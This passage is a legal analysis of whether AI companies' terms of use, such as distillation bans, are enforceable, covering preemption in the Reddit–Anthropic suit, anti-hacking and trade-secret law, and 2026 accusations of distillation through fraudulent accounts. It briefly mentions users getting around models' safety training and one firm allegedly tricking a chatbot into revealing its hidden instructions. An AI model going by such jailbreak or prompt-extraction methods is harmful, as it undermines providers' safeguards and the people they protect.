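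Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a defendant who moves a case to federal court has to justify the move, and that the judge must resolve any doubt against it. Thompson wrote that Anthropic was contractually bound, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) distinguishes "complete" preemption, which gives a federal court jurisdiction, from ordinary preemption, which is a defense. A defendant who fails to establish complete preemption can still raise ordinary preemption in state court.

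Anthropic did so in June 2026 by filing a demurrer, which asks a judge to dismiss a complaint as legally inadequate. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes its argument that Reddit was trying to enforce rights both equivalent to copyright and in conflict with it. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported that he seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. He appears not to have ruled by early December.

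Even if Reddit wins, an AI company could not easily use the result to defend a competition restriction. Reddit complains about bots, strain on its servers and broken promises to users about privacy. A competitor that pays for a chatbot's answers and trains on them may cause none of these harms. A Reddit win would be more useful for enforcing bans on automated extraction, which, like Reddit's complaints, concern how someone uses the service.

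Other courts have recently favored preemption, though in cases that did not depend on a contract. In a separate scraping suit, a federal court dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against the scraping firm SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity. The court held that bypassing technical barriers did not add an extra element to those claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). OpenAI likewise defeated an unjust enrichment claim by the publisher Ziff Davis, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

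Anthropic is thus arguing for broad preemption while its own terms forbid customers from building competing models. If Kahn agrees with Anthropic, a competitor that trains on Claude's answers can cite his decision against the company. If he disagrees, Anthropic will have to defend its scraping, but it can cite the ruling when it enforces its own terms. Henderson and Lemley foresaw this dilemma and think that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably gain more from broad preemption. If they win on fair use, preemption would also protect them from contract claims over the same training data.

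## What remains to stop misuse of closed and open models

A company whose contract claim fails can still sue under laws that do not depend on a contract. Henderson and Lemley consider claims for hacking, circumvention, trespass and theft of trade secrets, and expect little from any of them. They are probably right about customers who only break the terms of use. People who gain access to a service by lying or stealing are easier to sue, and AI companies have begun suing them.

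### Hacking, trespass and trade secrets

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorization or "exceeds authorized access." For years, website owners used the second phrase against people who broke their terms. The Supreme Court ruled out most of these claims in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he had a valid login and broke only the rule about what he could use it for. By the same reasoning, a ChatGPT customer who trains a rival model on its answers has not exceeded authorized access.

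Some scholars argue that using prompts to get around a model's safety training could count as hacking, because the user reaches a part of the model that the company had closed off. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the user only asked a question and received an answer. The argument is even weaker for an open-weight model, because the company has already released the weights.

The Ninth Circuit narrowed the Act's use against AI agents in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, and in March a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit vacated the order in August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges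 reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant worked through the user's own machine and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. They might decide differently about an agent that connects from its maker's servers. They also left contract and tort claims open, so website owners will probably rely more on their terms of service.

People face a greater legal risk once a company has shut them out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke the anti-hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Henderson and Lemley likewise think that AI companies have better claims against people who get around a login system than against people who misuse a valid account.

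Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as encryption. A chatbot shows its answers to the customer, and anyone can download an open-weight model, so neither has a lock to bypass. Another part of the section protects technology that limits copying, but it bans only the tools for defeating it. A company might argue that training its model to refuse to recite *Harry Potter* creates a lock. Henderson and Lemley doubt this, partly because users sometimes get past such refusals by accident. In 2024 the Copyright Office saw no need to exempt AI researchers from section 1201, because it did not regard getting around a model's safeguards as circumvention.

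Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, had some success against web scrapers around 2000. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court limited it. A former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the court held that distracting them was not trespass because the emails did not harm the company's computers. X revived its trespass claim against Bright Data by alleging server failures. A chatbot's maker would struggle to show such failures, because answering huge numbers of queries is its business.

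Trade secret law looks more promising, because courts have not held that copyright law displaces it. But Henderson and Lemley object that it permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of learning a secret. Asking a chatbot questions and studying its answers would seem to count as reverse engineering.

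An AI company would reply that this permission covers only people who obtained the product honestly. On this view, a lab that accepts a ban on distillation and knowingly breaks it has not obtained the product honestly, and the Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means. The company could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the Eleventh Circuit held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

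The reply is weak against an ordinary customer but stronger against a lab that opened its accounts under false names. Promising not to build a competing model doesn't oblige a customer to keep anything secret, and AI companies generally let customers publish the answers. Henderson and Lemley add that a standard-form contract that took away the right to reverse-engineer would probably be preempted itself. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about such contracts for ordinary software.

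### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 13 million from MiniMax, more than 3.4 million from Moonshot and more than 150,000 from DeepSeek. The labs wanted Claude's skill at coding and at using other software, among other abilities.

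Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the labs went through resellers that ran large pools of accounts. One reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

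Anthropic wrote that the labs had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, but it didn't name any law they had broken. Fortune (2026) nonetheless described Anthropic as accusing the labs of violating "corporate law."

Banning the accounts was not enough, because the resellers replaced each one. Anthropic therefore built tools to recognize distillation from patterns across many accounts and shared its findings with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. It also tightened identity checks on the types of account that resellers most often exploited and began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training, but it did not announce a lawsuit.

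A suit would have been difficult. If a reseller opened the accounts, the lab behind it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The lab could also raise a preemption defense against a claim that it broke the ban on training competing models. Anthropic would have a stronger claim over the false identities and the evasion of its regional restrictions, which concern access rather than copying. Even if it won, it might be unable to collect damages from a company in China.

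More accusations followed. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. In September Anthropic alleged that Chinese labs had sent their customers' prompts to Claude and presented its answers as their own. This exposed sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

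OpenAI took its complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, Just Security reported. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued any of these labs.

The US government does not appear to have sued them either, and has relied on export controls instead. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts the export of US technology to the companies on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). To limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centers, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses in November. That rule restricts a company's computing power whether or not it distills.

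Some evidence suggests that the technical defenses work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI, another Chinese lab, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This explanation comes from one anonymous source, but it is still better evidence than anyone has that the terms themselves work, since no court appears to have enforced them against a company for distilling a model.

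### Lawsuits against intruders

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court, alleging that they had used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service and had helped others use it to make harmful images. Microsoft relied on the anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws, among others, rather than on breach of its terms. The court let it seize a website that the group used, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants. Using a stolen key is a clear case of access without permission, so the suit is consistent with what Henderson and Lemley say about the anti-hacking law.

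In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in a Massachusetts federal court. It claimed breach of its terms of use, along with hacking and trade secret violations. It alleged that Pathway had logged in with a medical professional's credentials and tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. The case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether copyright law overrides the contract claim.

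### What the provider of an open-weight model can do

The provider of a closed model can close accounts without going to court, and OpenAI has closed the accounts of foreign groups that used its models for disinformation. But to find abusers, a provider may have to look through confidential conversations, and some misuse looks innocent even then, because a request for a fraudulent email can be identical to a request for a legitimate one. In October 2024 people could also use a version of ChatGPT without logging in, which left no account to ban.

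The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to monitor or close. Researchers are working on safeguards that would make a model's safety training harder to remove, but Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a user with unlimited resources could always defeat them.

The developer may learn of misuse only when the results appear in public, and must then work out who is responsible. Even then, that person may never have accepted the license.

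### Banning harmful uses by statute

Henderson and Lemley advise policymakers not to count on terms of use as a safeguard. They want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, courts to hold offenders liable in tort, and companies to put more effort into technical protection. A statute binds everyone, including people who never saw the license, and it comes from a public political process. But Henderson and Lemley don't want regulation for its own sake, and they oppose bans on open models.

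Congress has since taken this route for one of the harms they discuss, sexual images of real people made without consent. The Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A prosecutor doesn't need to show which model made an image or whether the offender accepted its license. However, the Act covers publishing an image or threatening to, but not making one and keeping it, and an anonymous offender is still hard to find.

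California's AI Transparency Act relies partly on a term about hidden markers that developers must put in their licenses. Henderson and Lemley think the firms that receive a model have very little incentive to comply with that term. That understates the Act, which also requires a firm to stop using a system once the developer has revoked its license, and lets government lawyers ask a court to enforce this duty. Because the duty comes from the statute, it doesn't depend on copyright or a valid contract. It may not cover someone who downloads an altered copy from a stranger, since that person never had a license for the developer to revoke.

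California lawmakers postponed the start of the Act from January to August 2, 2026, so on that timetable developers must now include the term. Starting in 2027, the same amendment also bars websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering systems that fail to mark their output. This rule is closer to what Henderson and Lemley recommend, because it applies directly to the places where copies circulate.

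### What unenforceable terms still do

Terms that would fail in court can still change behavior. A business may follow them to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one it would probably win. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when courts would not enforce it. A developer can therefore influence some users by stating in its license what it considers acceptable.

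A company's terms of use can also forbid customers to produce speech that the First Amendment stops the government from banning, including much hate speech and disinformation. This is the best argument for making some responsible-use restrictions enforceable. But enforcing them would give a few large companies more power over what people can read and write, and some of their rules may do harm. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis.

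Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to enforce competition restrictions long before responsible-use restrictions, because more money is at stake. Events in 2026 partly support this. Anthropic's most public campaign against rule-breakers targeted labs training competing models. But Anthropic also gave a safety reason, arguing that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons.

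Terms of use also burden safety researchers. The policy for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, forbids intentionally getting around the model's safety measures and has no exception for good-faith research, even though testing those measures often requires getting around them. Researchers have asked for legal protection, and Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened some of them over published results, claiming that their work amounted to distillation. Such threats may well lead university researchers to drop projects but are unlikely to deter fraudsters.

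Some officials have treated a violation of a company's terms as if it were a violation of the law. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. If copyright law overrides those policies, breaking them is a poor reason to call the competition unfair.

Newer proposals would penalize companies for terms that courts would not enforce. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 generative AI tools. Most give the provider broad rights to reuse whatever customers submit, and nearly all let it demand compensation from customers whose use leads to a copyright claim. About half require arbitration, although many of those exempt intellectual-property disputes. Newman and Sawicki recommend that lawmakers void some of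 the most one-sided terms. Because people often obey void terms anyway, they also suggest penalties for companies that use many such terms.

Their proposals concern customers' copyrights and ability to sue, so they would not affect competition restrictions or responsible-use restrictions. But the reasoning behind the penalties also applies to competition restrictions. If a ban on distillation deters researchers from lawful work, they may still avoid that work after a court rules the ban unenforceable. Penalties would make less sense for responsible-use restrictions, because many of them are valuable mainly as deterrents.
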